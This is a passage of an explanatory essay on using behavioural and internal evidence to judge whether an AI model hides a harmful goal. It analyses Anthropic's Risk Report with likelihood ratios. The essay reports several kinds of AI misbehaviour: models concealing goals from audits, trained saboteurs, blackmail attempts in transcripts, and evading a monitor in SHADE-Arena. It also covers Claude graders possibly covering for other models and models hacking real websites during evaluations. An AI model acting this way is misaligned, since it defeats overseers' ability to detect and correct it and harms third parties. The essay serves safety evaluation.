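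Internal evidence can help answer questions that behaviour leaves open. As Cooney and colleagues point out, a single dangerous action may be a mistake that is unlikely to happen again. Evidence that the model also held a harmful goal would be a better reason to expect further harm. When two models behave identically, as FAR.AI's concealing and honest models did when they denied having a goal, telling them apart requires evidence other than that behaviour.

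People sometimes act on evidence they can't interpret themselves. Patients agree to surgery because of a scan that only a specialist can read, often before they feel ill. They accept this because doctors have compared many earlier scans with what later happened to the patients. Redwood Research similarly says that internal evidence could be enough if what a tool detects inside a model also predicts how the model behaves. So a probe may have to be validated against behaviour before people can trust it, but they would not then need behavioural evidence to confirm each result. Probes have not yet been validated in this way for whole models, which makes Redwood Research's prediction reasonable for now.

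Behavioural evidence can be easy to understand and still have a low likelihood ratio. Suppose a long search produces a transcript in which a model attempts blackmail, and the same search would produce something similar from 95% of models with a harmful goal and 70% of those without one. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.4, so the transcript would raise a 10% probability that the model has a harmful goal to only 13%. A probe flag with a likelihood ratio of 30 would raise the same 10% to 77%. The transcript would probably still cause more alarm, because anyone can read it and few people would ask how often the search produces similar transcripts from benign models.

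### How Anthropic argues that a model is safe

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, combines many kinds of evidence about Claude Opus 4.6. One of the risks it covers is sabotage, in which a model uses its access to an organisation's systems to make a future catastrophe more likely. Anthropic rated this risk "very low but not negligible". Its main argument is that the model has no dangerous goal that it pursues consistently across ordinary use, and it makes three claims in support:

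- Models trained in Anthropic's usual way are relatively unlikely to have such a goal.
- An assessment using simulated scenarios, interpretability, monitoring of real use and outside testing found no evidence of one.
- Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such a goal from that assessment.

These claims fit Bayes' theorem well, though Anthropic doesn't present them that way. The claim about training concerns the prior odds of a hidden goal. The assessment supplies a clean result, and the claim about hiding implies that this result would be unlikely if the model had such a goal. A fourth claim is that even if this argument is wrong, Opus 4.6 would struggle to do great harm under Anthropic's safeguards, because it has limited ability to reason out of sight and carry out long plans.

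Anthropic says no single claim is enough to show whether a model is misaligned. It doesn't understand its models' internal states well enough to decide by examining one model in isolation, so it looks for agreement between different sources of evidence. Its case that a model has no misaligned goals is weaker for goals that appear only in certain situations, and Anthropic assumes that rare forms of such misalignment may exist undiscovered.

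#### The error rates it gives

The report gives neither a probability of a dangerous goal nor a likelihood ratio for the assessment as a whole. The closest thing to error rates comes from trials of Anthropic's auditing methods on models with known problems.

| Trial | Problem models caught | Result on comparison models |
|---|---|---|
| People audit a Claude 3.5 Haiku model with a hidden objective | The one model tested | None included |
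| Automated audit of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructed to behave oddly | 7 of 10 | None reported |
| Automated audit of Claude Sonnet 4 variants from realistic but flawed training | 4 of 4 | Milder concerning behaviour in all 4 |
| Person and AI agent audit Claude Sonnet 4.5 variants trained to sabotage | 3 of 3 | Neither of 2 flagged |

If an audit catches 7 of 10 models with the hidden property, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is roughly 35% to 93%. If benign models always passed, a clean audit would lower a 10% probability that a model has the property to between 0.7% and 6.8%. The trial with Sonnet 4 shows why comparison models matter. A test for "concerning behaviour" would have flagged every flawed variant and every comparison model, giving a likelihood ratio of 1. The audit was informative because it rated the flawed variants as worse than their comparison models.

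The saboteur trial has the clearest result, but nobody had trained those saboteurs to conceal what they were doing. Of the models in these exercises, only the Haiku model had extensive training to make its problem hard to find. Anthropic says its methods have improved since these trials, but it hasn't fully repeated the trials with its newest tools or on its most capable models, which would be the best at avoiding detection.

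Other evidence in the report comes without error rates. Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks investigating Opus 4.6, and Anthropic thinks they would probably have found a goal that was active in many situations, but isn't certain. Anthropic also had Claude Opus 4.5 score its training environments from 0 to 100 for how much they might encourage a model to seek power. None of the environments it managed to score got more than 18. Including a few environments designed to reward power-seeking would have shown whether the scorer could recognise them.

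Anthropic's report includes evidence about hiding from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model is told to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when the monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic infers that a model with a real hidden goal and similar skill would be "overwhelmingly likely to be caught". This is right for a model that tries often, since three independent attempts would all succeed only 0.6% of the time, but a model that waited for one good opportunity would have nearly a one in five chance of succeeding. Anthropic says the test isn't strong evidence, partly because it didn't fine-tune the model to do its best. It also reports that a second test, of whether a model could misbehave too rarely for testers to notice, worked so badly that it has no confidence in the results. Because the report includes failed tests like this, it's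 less likely that Anthropic selected only favourable ones.

#### Whether the lines of argument are independent

The claims share some weak points. The low prior is based partly on the wide use of earlier Claude models without warning signs, which is weak evidence if those models could hide such signs. Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model might do nothing noticeable for months, though it thinks this very unlikely without earlier failures that would have given a warning. Claude models also grade many of the tests, so one Claude model might cover for another. Researchers checked the graders in the most important settings by reading transcripts for tens of hours, many chosen without using the graders' scores, and didn't find many serious misses.

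Anthropic took other steps that make the evidence less dependent on a single assumption. It ran most of its important tests both with and without steering the model's activations away from the belief that it was being tested. It also used data from real use, where the model has less reason to expect a test. The claim about limited hidden reasoning rests partly on separate experiments. In one, Opus 4.6 solved maths problems just as well when researchers replaced its written reasoning with a paraphrase, so it probably wasn't hiding useful information in the wording.

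METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4. It agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but thought the model could in theory be doing significant "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the evaluations wouldn't make obvious.

The August 2026 edition of the risk report makes the shared assumption more explicit. According to thezvi's critical commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, the report starts from the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. It therefore has much the same weakness as the three clean tests, because a model able to hide from all of Anthropic's observations would defeat them together, however many more Anthropic collected.

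By then Anthropic had raised its rating for catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so the rating changed because of behaviour, as Redwood Research would expect. The incidents also bear on how reliably Anthropic notices problems. thezvi objects that Anthropic had run an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three cases, and found out only through a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. The internet access may explain how the models were able to do harm, but it doesn't explain why nobody noticed sooner, which matters because an argument from the absence of warning signs assumes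 that somebody would notice them.
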